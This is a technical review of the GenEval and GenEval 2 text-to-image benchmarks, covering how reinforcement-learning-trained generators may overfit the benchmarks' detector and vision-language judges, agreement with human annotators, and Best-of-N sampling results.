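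The result is less informative about the checker, because the 20 unseen objects are still among the 80 classes that GenEval's detector recognises, and the same rules apply to them. If the policy has learned to place objects far apart on a bare background because the detector then makes fewer mistakes, the same layout will work for a new object too. The table would look similar whether the policy had learned a general skill or a general way of suiting the detector.

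Liu and colleagues trained a model on prompts for two, three or four objects, and its score on prompts for five and six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. The model clearly learned something about numbers it hadn't practised, but it still failed more than half the time, compared with 5% of the time on GenEval's own counting prompts. Some of those failures may be the checker's errors. Ghosh and colleagues compared the checker with human annotators only on GenEval's prompts, which go up to four objects, and overlapping objects were already causing errors on those.

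### New wording

*PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording alone. Qwen-2.5-VL paraphrased GenEval's prompts while keeping their meaning, and GenEval still scored the images.

| Model | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, untrained | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Trained with Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Trained with DiffusionNFT | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The paraphrases raised the untrained model's score and lowered the scores of both trained models. Flow-GRPO's lead over the untrained model fell from 0.34 to 0.18, so nearly half of its apparent advantage depended on the wording of the prompts. Deduplication can't reveal this because the test prompts still use the same templates as the training prompts.

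Wang and colleagues conclude that the trained models memorise superficial features of the language and don't understand the visual concepts. This conclusion seems too strong, since a score of 0.81 is still far above the untrained model's 0.63. The paraphrases may also have changed more than the wording, because they come from a prompt-enhancement tool that may add scenery or detail. A policy that has learned to draw a bare arrangement of objects could do worse when a prompt describes a scene.

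Accuracy on text prompts fell much less, from 0.89 to 0.86 for both trained models. One explanation is that GPT-4o wrote the training prompts for that task, presumably in more varied language than GenEval's templates. Another is that a paraphrase has to keep the quoted words, which are the part the OCR reward checks.

PromptRL, the training method proposed in the paper, varies the prompts by training a language model to rewrite them while the image generator is also being trained. Some images in each group use the original prompt and the rest use rewritten ones. This should make the generator less dependent on one wording, but both models still learn from the same reward. If objects on a plain background pass the detector more often, training will encourage the language model to write prompts that specify plain backgrounds.

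### Other benchmarks

T2I-CompBench++ has more open-ended prompts than GenEval, and mostly different objects and relations. Liu and colleagues tested their GenEval-trained model on it without further training.

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| 2D-spatial | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| 3D-spatial | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Numeracy | 0.593 | 0.675 |
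| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |

The 2D-spatial score nearly doubled, so the policy can place objects correctly outside GenEval's templates. Position prompts were also the largest part of its training. The GenEval reward doesn't measure texture, and the texture score fell by 0.01, which may not be meaningful.

T2I-CompBench++ also uses an object detector to compute its spatial and numeracy scores, and two detectors can share weaknesses. For example, both are likely to detect well-separated objects more reliably than overlapping ones, so a policy that learned to suit one would probably score better with the other too. The large spatial gain is therefore strong evidence that what the policy learned transfers to a new style of prompt, but weaker evidence that it transfers to a new evaluator.

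OmniGen2 can generate images from text, edit images, and place people or objects from reference pictures in new scenes, so it can be used to test how far GenEval training affects other tasks. Training on GenEval alone raised its GenEval score from 0.78 to 0.94. On scales of 0 to 10, its score on GEdit, an editing benchmark, rose from 6.28 to 6.30, and its score on OmniContext, which tests the use of reference pictures, rose from 7.18 to 7.24. Training on editing alone raised the OmniContext score more, to 7.71. Wu and colleagues chose GenEval partly because they expected its skills to overlap with those needed for the other tasks, but training on it alone hardly changed the scores on those tasks.

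The full OmniGen2 curriculum trained the model on editing, then GenEval, then reference pictures. This raised its score for matching prompts on OneIG-Bench, a broader test of image generation, from 0.787 to 0.829. Wu and colleagues present this as evidence that the training didn't overfit to its rewards. But their table has no row for GenEval training alone, so the gain could have come from the other two stages. Changing the order of the three stages moved the score by less than 0.01.

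### A second judge

The strongest test of whether a gain reflects better images is to give them to a judge that played no part in training. *UniEvo-VL* does this with GenEval's own prompts. Its training uses no reward from the detector. Instead, a critic examines an image and describes what is wrong, and a program adds the corrections to the prompt. The generator then learns to produce from the original prompt what a slowly updated copy of itself would produce from the corrected one.

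Wu and colleagues scored the finished images with GenEval's detector and, separately, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered an average of 3.8 yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether an object was present or had the right colour. The share of questions passed isn't directly comparable with the GenEval score, because a single error fails the whole image in GenEval, but it can be used to calculate the minimum share of images that passed every question. If 4.7% of the answers are failures, at most 17.8% of the images can contain one, so at least 82% must have passed every question. The last column gives this minimum, ignoring GenEval's equal weighting of the six tasks.

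| Qwen-Image version | GenEval score | Gemini questions passed | Images passing every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.747 | 95.3% | at least 82% |
| Trained with Qwen3-VL as critic | 0.808 | 96.9% | at least 88% |
| Same critic, with corrected prompts tested first | 0.818 | 97.4% | at least 90% |
| Trained with GPT-5.6 Luna as critic | 0.882 | 98.8% | at least 95% |

Both judges rank the four versions in the same order, which is good evidence that training improved the images. But in the last row, the detector rejects about 12% of the images, while Gemini rejects no more than 5%. Either Gemini accepts some flawed images or the detector rejects some correct ones, and Wu and colleagues consider the detector's errors a likely cause.

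A generator that makes nearly every image correct may still score only around 0.88 if it hasn't learned which correct images the detector rejects. To reach 0.95, a model trained on the detector may have to learn what the detector accepts as well as how to do the task. Flow-GRPO started from a different generator, so the table doesn't prove that this happened there. Judging Flow-GRPO's images with Gemini would help settle the question.

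Testing with a new verifier can also show that very little of the improvement carried over. Li and colleagues' model, trained on GenEval 2 prompts, barely improved on their coloured-shapes task, where both the prompts and the verifier were new to it.

### Scores of 0.95 to 0.97 in published rankings

Papers still rank generators by their GenEval scores. *PromptRL* claims the state of the art with a score of 0.97, and Wu and colleagues cite OmniGen2's score of 0.95, compared with Qwen-Image's 0.91, as a sign that their reinforcement learning works. Nahim and colleagues collect the GenEval, OCR and PickScore results of methods related to Flow-GRPO in one table and warn that gains on one benchmark don't always transfer to another setting.

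A gap of 0.01 corresponds to about 22 of the 2,212 images in the test. If a model with Flow-GRPO's task scores generated all its images again from new noise, its overall score would typically change by about 0.004. A gap of 0.02 between two models is therefore probably not luck, though a gap of 0.01 could be. Wu and colleagues nevertheless cite scores of 0.95 against 0.94 as part of their evidence that training on editing and GenEval together works better than training on GenEval alone.

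Differences between test set-ups affect scores more than chance does. *PromptRL* measured 0.92 for Flow-GRPO at a resolution of 1,024 pixels with 20 sampling steps, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 0.95. *OmniGen2* lists the model SD3-medium at 0.62 in one table and 0.74 in another, possibly because the figures belong to different versions. Rewriting the prompts with a language model raised the score of BAGEL, another generator, from 0.82 to 0.88. Each of these differences is larger than the gap between 0.95 and 0.97.

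The rankings also mix models that trained on GenEval-style prompts or on the detector's verdicts with models that did not. *OmniGen2* marks which models used a language model to rewrite the prompts, but it doesn't mark this difference in training. Its comparison also shows that GenEval rank is a poor guide to general ability. OmniGen2 leads Qwen-Image on GenEval but trails it on OneIG-Bench, 0.47 to 0.54. Janus-Pro beats FLUX.1-dev on GenEval, 0.80 to 0.66, but loses to it on OneIG-Bench, 0.26 to 0.43. OneIG-Bench also covers text, style and diversity, so these reversals don't prove that any model was overfitted to GenEval.

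### The same question on GenEval 2

A new benchmark doesn't remove the problem if developers again use its judge in training. GenEval 2 replaces the detector with Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that answers questions about each image, and bases the score on the probabilities the model gives to the right answers. Wu and colleagues used Qwen3-VL models of the same size as the critic in some of their *UniEvo-VL* runs. They carefully removed matching scenes to keep the training and test prompts separate, but in those runs closely related models supplied both the feedback and the test score.

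The results don't suggest this inflated the score. With Qwen3-VL as critic, the GenEval 2 score went from 32.6 to 32.4 out of 100, while the share of Gemini's questions that the images passed rose from 81.7% to 82.2%. If the generator had been exploiting Qwen3-VL's errors, the GenEval 2 score would probably have risen with no improvement on Gemini's questions. Training with GPT-5.6 Luna as critic gave the highest scores from both judges, at 35.5 and 83.2%.

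The way the feedback enters training may explain this. A critic that describes a missing cup gives the generator a correction to imitate, and the generator never receives its image's score. Training a policy directly on Qwen3-VL's answer probabilities would reward images that raise them, whether or not the cup is there.

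## GenEval's growing disagreement with human judges, and GenEval 2

GenEval has used the same detector since 2023, while the generators it tests have changed a great deal. In *GenEval 2*, from Facebook Research, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this problem benchmark drift. A fixed detector works well on images from its own time, but its results agree less with human judgements as newer generators produce different images. The researchers collected human judgements for eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. GenEval's score was close to the human score for the oldest generator but 17.7 percentage points below it for the newest.

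### The human comparison

Each of the eight generators made one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, and six also made images from longer, more detailed versions of the prompts. Three annotators judged each of the 7,742 images, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 85.1% of the images.

The annotators answered two questions about each image, whether it matched its prompt and whether its objects were well formed. Only the first answer counts towards the human score. The second question was meant to keep annotators from marking down a correct image because it was badly drawn. In one example from the instructions, a picture of two dogs matches "two dogs" even though one has two faces. Like GenEval's score, the human score therefore measures only whether images match their prompts, and a high score doesn't mean that people liked the pictures.

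| Generator | GenEval | Human | Human minus GenEval | GenEval, longer prompts | Human, longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | | |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | | |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
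| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

The 17.7 points are the difference between GenEval's and the annotators' average scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Google's generator, on the original prompts. The share of images on which they disagreed may be larger, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel in an average. The annotators rejected 6.9% of Gemini's images, so GenEval wrongly accepted at most that many. If we ignore the equal weighting of the six tasks, GenEval wrongly rejected between 17.7% and 24.6% of all the images, and at least 72% of the images it failed were correct according to the annotators.

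Errors of this size can change a ranking. With the longer prompts, human judges scored Gemini and FLUX.1-dev highest, but GenEval placed both below Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. FLUX.1-dev, BAGEL, Qwen-Image and Gemini all had human scores of 94.8 or more on these prompts, so the benchmark has little room left to separate the best models. Kamath and colleagues conclude that it has been saturated for over a year.

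### Whether the checker itself got worse

Much of the widening gap could appear even if the checker's error rates had never changed. If it always rejected 20% of correct images and accepted 19% of wrong ones, these errors would roughly cancel on a weak generator, but on a strong one, where almost every image is correct, wrong rejections would far outnumber wrong acceptances. A checker with these fixed error rates would give Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 44.9, Stable Diffusion XL 53.5 and Gemini 75.8, all within half a point of their real GenEval scores.

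Fixed error rates would also give Qwen-Image 75.4, but its real score is 81.4, so they don't explain the whole pattern. With the longer prompts, people rated FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image almost equally, but GenEval's score was 15.7 points too low for FLUX.1-dev and only 7.6 too low for Qwen-Image. This difference is better evidence for the drift argument than the trend over time, because it suggests that the checker's errors depend on what a generator's images look like. FLUX.1-dev is the older of the two, so release date alone doesn't explain the errors.

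The starting point of the trend is also uncertain. In the 2023 study by Ghosh and colleagues, annotators rated images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 about 7 points higher than the checker did, whereas the new annotators rated its images 2.4 points lower than the checker did. The two studies used different images and instructions, which may explain differences of a few points.

### Where the errors come from

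Objects tend to appear in particular settings in the COCO photographs used to train the detector. Dining tables, for example, usually have chairs or people around them and are usually photographed from above. The detector labelled a dining table in an image from BAGEL as a bench, with a confidence of 0.86, and GenEval failed the image because the detector had found no dining table. In another BAGEL image, which correctly showed a toothbrush floating above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, probably because COCO's toothbrushes appear in bathrooms and hands while its birds appear in the sky. *DynEval* (2026), which presents a rival evaluation method, also identifies dependence on the detector as GenEval's characteristic failure.

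The position rule also causes errors. If a suitcase stands under a table, their bounding boxes overlap heavily, so GenEval would probably mark a correct image as wrong.

Kamath and colleagues also call CLIP, which classifies the colours, unreliable for recent images, but both failures they illustrate come from the detector. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) shows some apparent colour errors. For a prompt with a white toilet and a red apple, the checker classified the apple as pink. In another image, it classified a green tennis racket as brown. GPT-5.5 judged both images correct.

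### GPT-5.5's review of 227 failures

Those examples come from a larger review. EPIC improves images without training the generator. It turns the prompt into a list of requirements, checks each image against the list, and edits or redraws the image until it meets every requirement or the budget runs out. Mun and colleagues ran EPIC on GenEval's prompts and gave GPT-5.5 the 227 images that GenEval marked as failures.

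| Task | Failed by GenEval | Correct according to GPT-5.5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | 90 | 75 | 83% |
| Colors | 41 | 29 | 71% |
| Counting | 41 | 35 | 85% |
| Position | 36 | 32 | 89% |
| Two object | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Single object | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| All | 227 | 190 | 84% |

GPT-5.5 overturned 84% of the failures, which doesn't mean that GenEval rejects 84% of correct images. EPIC's task scores are consistent with the usual four images per prompt, which would make 2,212 images in total. If GPT-5.5 was right every time and every passing image was correct, GenEval wrongly rejected about 9% of the correct images, and EPIC's true score was about 98% rather than the reported 90%.

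Nobody checked the images that passed, though, so the review could only raise the score. If 5% of those images had passed wrongly, the true score would be about 94%.

The reviewer is also a model and may be too lenient. Mun and colleagues also had a reason to question the benchmark, since EPIC scored 90.0 on the original GenEval, well below the 96.3 and 96.4 of two competing methods. They reviewed only EPIC's failures, so these figures can't correct the comparison between methods. Still, the human scores for Gemini independently imply that most of the Gemini images GenEval failed were correct. Together, the two results make it likely that GenEval now fails more correct images than wrong ones when the generator is strong.

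### What false rejections do in training

In training, a false rejection pushes the policy away from a correct picture. Suppose the prompt is "a photo of a toothbrush above a bus", and all eight images in a group are correct. In six of them a hand holds the toothbrush, and the detector recognises it. In the other two the toothbrush floats in the sky, and the detector misclassifies it as a bird. Each of the six accepted images gets an advantage of +0.58, and each of the two rejected images gets −1.73. Partial credit for finding the bus wouldn't change these values.

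Training then makes the correct image of a floating toothbrush less likely and the image with a hand, which the prompt didn't mention, more likely. Over many updates, the policy could learn to imitate the settings in which objects appear in COCO's photographs, adding a hand to every toothbrush and chairs to every dining table. The GenEval score would keep rising, even though the images matched their prompts no more often. No published experiment has directly tested this, but it follows from the update rule if the detector's errors depend on the setting.

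The stronger the generator, the more of its remaining gain on GenEval has to come from changing images that were already correct. To rise from 75.4 to 95, a generator like Gemini would need another 19.6% of its images to pass. People judge at most 6.9% of its images to be wrong, so at least 12.7 of the 19.6 points would have to come from images that were already correct. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would need 25.4 points to reach 95, up to 23.0 of which could come from correcting wrong images. Training on this reward can therefore improve a weaker generator's real skill a lot, but it would mostly teach a stronger one to suit the detector.

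Training also changes which errors remain. A policy trained against the detector will have stopped producing many of the pictures that the detector wrongly rejects, so wrong acceptances may make up more of the remaining errors. The audit by Kamath and colleagues didn't include the Flow-GRPO models, so GenEval's strictness towards ordinary generators doesn't establish that it is strict towards those trained against its detector.

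False rejections do less harm when a method uses a checker only to search for a good image. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 1,000 decisions by EPIC's checker, and Mun and colleagues used this review to estimate that the checker recognised only 61.8% of satisfied requirements. When the checker rejects a correct image, EPIC uses part of its budget on another attempt. The search may still favour images that the checker recognises easily, but the generator's weights don't change, and another user can run the generator with a different checker.

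### The prompts in GenEval 2

GenEval 2 keeps the template format but makes the prompts much harder. It has 800 prompts, 100 each with 3, 4 and so on up to 10 required elements. An element is an object, a number, an attribute or a relation, so "three pink pigs" has three elements and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five.

| | GenEval | GenEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 553 | 800 |
| Objects | 80, all from COCO | 40, half of them from COCO |
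| Attributes | 10 colours | 18, covering colours, patterns and materials |
| Relations | 4 positions | 6 positions and 3 verbs |
| Numbers | 2 to 4 | 2 to 7 |
| Judge | Mask2Former and CLIP | Qwen3-VL-8B |

The new positions are "in front of" and "behind", which GenEval's two-dimensional rule can't test. The verbs are "chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over", used only between animals. Other words combine at random, so a prompt may include a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo.

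Human annotators judged images for half of the prompts, one annotator per image, and marked each element separately. Qwen-Image with longer prompts did best, drawing 85.3% of the elements correctly but satisfying only 35.8% of the prompts in full. If errors were independent and each element had an 85.3% chance of being right, a three-element prompt would succeed 62% of the time and a ten-element prompt 20% of the time. The average over the eight prompt lengths would be 38%, close to the observed rate. The actual decline with length was steeper. Gemini, for example, satisfied 58% of the three-element prompts and 4% of the ten-element prompts.

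### How Soft-TIFA scores an image

GenEval 2's scoring method, Soft-TIFA, combines ideas from two earlier methods, TIFA and VQAScore. *TIFA* (2023) splits a prompt into separate questions, has a vision-language model answer them from the image, and uses the share of right answers as the score. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) introduced VQAScore, which is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the whole prompt. Soft-TIFA uses one question per element of the prompt and records the probability that the model assigns to each right answer.

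Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with an image from FLUX.1-dev for "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", a prompt with seven elements.

| Question | Right answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| How many bicycles are in the image? | four | 0.00000008 |
| What color are the bicycles? | white | 0.99 |
| Are there any bicycles in the image? | yes | 0.99 |
| Are the bicycles in front of the cows? | yes | 0.99 |
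| How many cows are in the image? | three | 0.00000005 |
| Are the cows plastic? | yes | 0.99 |
| Are there any cows in the image? | yes | 0.99 |

The probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ give two scores:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad \text{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) is 0.71 here, which matches the five of seven elements that are correct in the image. The geometric mean (GM) is 0.01 because two near-zero factors pull down the whole product. The AM estimates the fraction of elements that are correct, and the GM is meant to estimate whether the image satisfies the whole prompt.

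The released program, Meta's *GenEval2*, instructs Qwen3-VL-8B to answer each question in one word. It adds up the probabilities of equivalent forms of the answer's first token, such as "four", "Four" and "4". It also replaces the colour question above with "Are the bicycles white?", which contains the expected answer.

### Agreement with people

Kamath and colleagues compared scoring methods using AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen correct image higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would get 50%. The table covers both the original and the longer GenEval 2 prompts.

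| Model answering the questions | TIFA | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA (GM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 89.8% | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.0% | 88.1% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 91.6% | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 91.2% | 90.6% |

Soft-TIFA is the most accurate method with all three Qwen models, but not with GPT-4o. On the original prompts alone, its lead over VQAScore with Qwen3-VL is small (94.2% vs. 93.5%).

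The Qwen models came out between August 2024 and September 2025, so they could be used to test whether vision-language judges also drift. With VQAScore, each model's scores matched human judgments well for generators older than the model and less well for newer ones. Replacing the detector with a vision-language model therefore doesn't prevent drift. Soft-TIFA's agreement with human judgments declined less, possibly because short questions about single elements are easier to answer for unfamiliar images. Kamath and colleagues warn that it may still drift over a longer period.

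### The case against the new judge

AUROC measures only whether a method ranks images correctly, so the method's scores can still be far from the human ones. For Gemini, the geometric mean was 44.6, while people found that 31.0% of its images satisfied the whole prompt. GenEval 2's score for this generator was therefore 13.6 points too high, an error nearly as large as GenEval's underestimate.

Part of the excess comes from the formula, which takes a geometric mean. If Qwen3-VL-8B gives six of seven elements a probability of 1 and the seventh 0.01, the image scores 0.52, though a person who agreed that the seventh element was wrong would fail it. If the seventh probability were 0.0000001, the score would be 0.10. The penalty for a mistake therefore depends heavily on how low a probability the model assigns to the wrong element.

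A policy could exploit this if the geometric mean became a training reward. For example, if a seven-element prompt asks for six rabbits, a clear picture of five might score 0.10. For a crowded picture with overlapping rabbits, the model might assign "six" a probability of 0.2, which would raise the score to 0.79. Training would then favour the crowded picture even if it also had five rabbits. This follows from the formula and is not an observed result. GenEval's detector creates the opposite pressure because it favours objects that are clearly separated.

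Qwen3-VL-8B also makes errors. On verbs, people gave four recent generators an average score of 65.0 and Soft-TIFA gave them 31.4, so it seems to reject many correct pictures of one animal chasing another. These false rejections would push a policy trained on the scores towards the depictions of chasing that the model recognises.

A larger model from the same family errs in both directions. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompts with negation, compared Qwen3-VL-32B's judgments with human labels on 600 images. The model passed 32 images that people rejected, about one in six of those it passed, and failed 37 that people accepted. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so they barely affected the model's overall acceptance rate, which was 33.5% compared with 34.3% for people.

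The questions leave out many faults. The list for the bicycles and cows doesn't cover extra animals, fused wheels or a missing background, so a picture with the right bicycles and cows could also contain a dozen dogs and still get a full score. Hong and colleagues describe predefined rewards in general as partial and therefore vulnerable to hacking, whether they come from a detector or a vision-language model.

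Mun and colleagues report that EPIC, a search method that requires no training, raised the geometric mean Soft-TIFA score of FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a recent open generator, from 34.2 to 71.5 on GenEval 2. They collected human ratings only for DrawBench, where raters showed no significant preference between EPIC's images and the generator's ordinary ones for either quality or fit with the prompt. The gain on GenEval 2 may still be real, because DrawBench has fewer of the long combinations that EPIC handles well, but confirming it would require human ratings of the GenEval 2 images.

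An easier precaution is to use a second judge. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports the official Qwen3-VL-8B scores alongside scores from InternVL3.5-38B, a vision-language model from another family, on the same questions. But neither judge would catch the dozen dogs, because neither is asked about them.

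## GenEval-trained models on harder prompts, with one sample and with many

Wang and Ying tested how much of a GenEval-trained model's skill carries over to GenEval 2. They generated 128 images for each GenEval 2 prompt with versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that had been trained on GenEval prompts with the detector reward. With one image per prompt, Flow-GRPO's model kept a small part of its lead over the untrained model. When only the best of each model's 128 images counted, the untrained model scored higher.

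### One image per prompt

The GenEval 2 scores below are geometric means of Qwen3-VL-8B's answer probabilities, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Guidance | GenEval | GenEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | yes | 0.63 | 0.180 |
| Flow-GRPO, official model | yes | 0.95 | 0.235 |
| Untrained | no | | 0.100 |
| DiffusionNFT | no | 0.95 | 0.183 |

Flow-GRPO closed 86% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on GenEval, but only 7% on GenEval 2. Equal gains shouldn't be expected, since GenEval 2's prompts are much harder. The 0.055 gain on GenEval 2 is small but probably not due to chance. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* estimates that this generator's GenEval 2 score varies by about 0.013 between runs with one image per prompt, and Wang and Ying averaged over 128 images per prompt.

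The DiffusionNFT result depends on classifier-free guidance, a standard way of making images follow their prompts more closely. At each step the network predicts a velocity with the prompt and another without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$v = v_{\text{none}} + w\,(v_{\text{prompt}} - v_{\text{none}})$$

With $w = 1$, the sampler follows only the prediction made with the prompt. Wang and Ying used $w = 4.5$ for the guided models. Guidance doubles the compute needed for each image, because the network runs twice at every step.

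DiffusionNFT trains a model to work without guidance. Its model scored 0.083 higher on GenEval 2 than the unguided original, a larger gain than Flow-GRPO's. But people normally run the original with guidance, and the gain over that version is 0.003. Switching to the DiffusionNFT model would therefore produce images with half the compute but hardly improve how well they match GenEval 2's prompts. Guidance alone has a large effect on this generator. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested the untrained model on 87 GenEval-style prompts and found that the share of correct images rose from 22.1% without guidance to 43.6% at $w = 4.5$.

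### Up to 128 images per prompt

Best-of-N generates N images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. At N = 128, the untrained model scored 0.685 on GenEval 2 and Flow-GRPO's model scored 0.666. Both scored much higher than at N = 1, but the untrained model improved more. Each score comes from a single batch of 128 images per prompt, so the untrained model's 0.019 lead is less certain than Flow-GRPO's lead at N = 1.

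The same reversal appeared with another generator, BAGEL, which, unlike Stable Diffusion, can write out its reasoning before it draws. Wang and Ying trained it on GenEval with UniGRPO, a method that updates the reasoning and the image generation together. Its GenEval score rose from 0.74 to 0.85, and its GenEval 2 score with one image also rose. But on GenEval 2 it scored lower than the untrained model with four images per prompt (0.406 versus 0.419) and with 64 (0.689 versus 0.717).

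Flow-GRPO's model also fell behind at large N on ConceptMix, a benchmark whose prompts combine several visual concepts, including artistic styles. Given a prompt for three animals in a graffiti style, the model often drew all three but missed the style. GenEval training includes no style requests, so it may have weakened the model's response to them. But this is a single example, which Wang and Ying chose to illustrate the problem.

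Models trained on the OCR reward kept their lead over the untrained model, though the lead shrank as N grew. Wang and Ying tested them on 800 prompts from TextInVision, a benchmark for rendering text in images. The requested texts average 36.4 characters, about twice the training average, and 90% of the prompts place the text in a complex scene or on a constrained surface. They scored the images with the same rule used in training, so Best-of-N could select a sign with the phrase painted twice.

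Bhatnagar ran a similar comparison on 200 other text prompts, using a separate judge. PaddleOCR picked the best of the untrained model's images, and a vision-language model then read the text without access to the prompt. The untrained model needed between five and six images to match one from the OCR-trained model.

### Why rare images decide the result

Wang and Ying explain the reversal with quantiles. Suppose all the images a model might draw for a prompt are ranked from the lowest score to the highest. The quantile $Q(u)$ is the score at fraction $u$ of the way up, so 90% of images score no higher than $Q(0.9)$. Let $\Delta Q(u)$ be the trained model's quantile minus the untrained model's, averaged over prompts. The trained model's lead with Best-of-N is then exactly

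$$A_N = \int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

The weight $N u^{N-1}$ is the probability density of the best image's rank. All N images fall below rank $u$ with probability $u^N$, and the derivative of $u^N$ is $N u^{N-1}$. Every rank has the same weight at N = 1, but the top 1% of images has 72% of the weight at N = 128.

For example, suppose an untrained model scores 0.9 on a tenth of its images and 0.1 on the rest, while a trained model always scores 0.3. The trained model is 0.2 ahead over the lower nine tenths of the ranking and 0.6 behind over the top tenth. Its lead is therefore

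$$A_1 = 0.2 \times 0.9 - 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.12$$

$$A_8 = 0.2 \times 0.9^8 - 0.6 \times (1 - 0.9^8) = -0.26$$

With one image, the trained model scores 0.30 and the untrained model scores 0.18. With eight, the untrained model has a 57% chance of producing at least one of its good images, and its score rises to 0.56 while the trained model's stays at 0.30. The untrained model overtakes the trained model at three images.

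On GenEval 2, the models trained with Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard show this pattern. Their typical images score higher than the untrained model's, but their best images score lower. Because the formula is an identity, it only restates this reversal in terms of the score distribution and doesn't explain why training lowered the top scores.

### Training for the best image in a set

Ordinary GRPO reinforces images that score above their group's average. Wang and Ying propose Quantile Utility Policy Optimization (QUPO), which also gives credit for raising the best score in a set of images. It maximises

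$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{T} k^{\alpha} B_k$$

where $B_k$ is the expected Best-of-k score, $T$ the largest set size and $\alpha$ the setting that determines how much large sets count. The main run on Stable Diffusion used $T = 16$ and $\alpha = -0.5$. For each $k$, an image's advantage is the average best score among sets of $k$ images that include it, minus the average best score among sets drawn from the rest of the group.

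In a group of four images that score 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, each image with 0.6 gets an advantage of +0.1 when $k = 1$, because the other three average 0.5. When $k = 3$, its advantage is −0.1, because the sets that include that image have an average best score of 0.8, while the one set without it has a best score of 0.9. The image with 0.9 has a positive advantage in both cases. In this group, training on the best of three therefore discourages the mediocre images that training on the average score encourages.

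The next table gives GenEval 2 scores. For Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard, Wang and Ying chose earlier checkpoints to match QUPO's GenEval score.

| Training | GenEval | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.180 | 0.337 | 0.498 | 0.630 | 0.685 |
| Flow-GRPO, stopped early | 0.88 | 0.204 | 0.326 | 0.455 | 0.578 | 0.632 |
| GRPO-Guard, stopped early | 0.88 | 0.201 | 0.315 | 0.433 | 0.546 | 0.599 |
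| QUPO with $T = 1$ | 0.79 | 0.207 | 0.355 | 0.501 | 0.624 | 0.673 |
| Best-of-16 only | 0.75 | 0.191 | 0.352 | 0.513 | 0.642 | 0.695 |
| QUPO | 0.88 | 0.229 | 0.384 | 0.533 | 0.651 | 0.700 |

Neither stopping early nor GRPO-Guard's limits on update size prevented the reversal. Both early checkpoints fell behind the untrained model by N = 4, so the loss isn't confined to the end of training, when the GenEval score approaches its maximum.

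With $T = 1$, QUPO trains on the average score, much as Flow-GRPO does, but without dividing by the group's standard deviation. That model kept its lead longer but still ended behind at N = 128. The division, which magnifies small score gaps according to *Pref-GRPO*, may therefore make the reversal worse, but the reversal also occurs without it.

QUPO scored higher than the untrained model at every N. Its lead at N = 128 is only 0.015, but the variants with $T$ of 8 or more all scored between 0.691 and 0.701 there, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Elsewhere it mostly preserved the untrained model's performance, scoring 0.718 against 0.717 on BAGEL at N = 64 and 0.856 against 0.854 on ConceptMix at large N. On GenEval it reached 0.88, below the 0.95 of Flow-GRPO's official model.

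QUPO uses the same detector reward as before. The method favours rare high scores whatever their cause, so if a false detection gave one image in a group an unusually high score, that image would receive extra credit.

### Selection by the judge that sets the score

In the main GenEval 2 results, Qwen3-VL-8B both picked the best image and supplied its score. A large N therefore makes it more likely that the batch contains a better image, but also that it contains a wrong image the judge scores highly. If the judge gave a high score to one in a hundred wrong images, a batch of 128 wrong images would have a 72% chance of containing at least one with a high score.

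Wang and Ying repeated the comparison with other judges. In one version, InternVL3.5-8B both picked the image and scored it, and in another, Qwen3.5-9B picked the image and InternVL3.5-8B scored it. The untrained model still overtook Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard in both, so the reversal doesn't depend on errors peculiar to Qwen3-VL-8B. But all these judges are vision-language models that answer the same list of questions, so they may share errors.

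Bhatnagar had people judge a related comparison, using Flow-GRPO's public model and 398 new prompts in GenEval's templates. The prompts include 258 that combine GenEval's objects in harder ways and 140 that name everyday objects outside the 80 classes GenEval's detector recognises. For each prompt, InternVL3.5-8B picked one of 16 images from the untrained model, and the judges compared it with one unselected image from the trained model.

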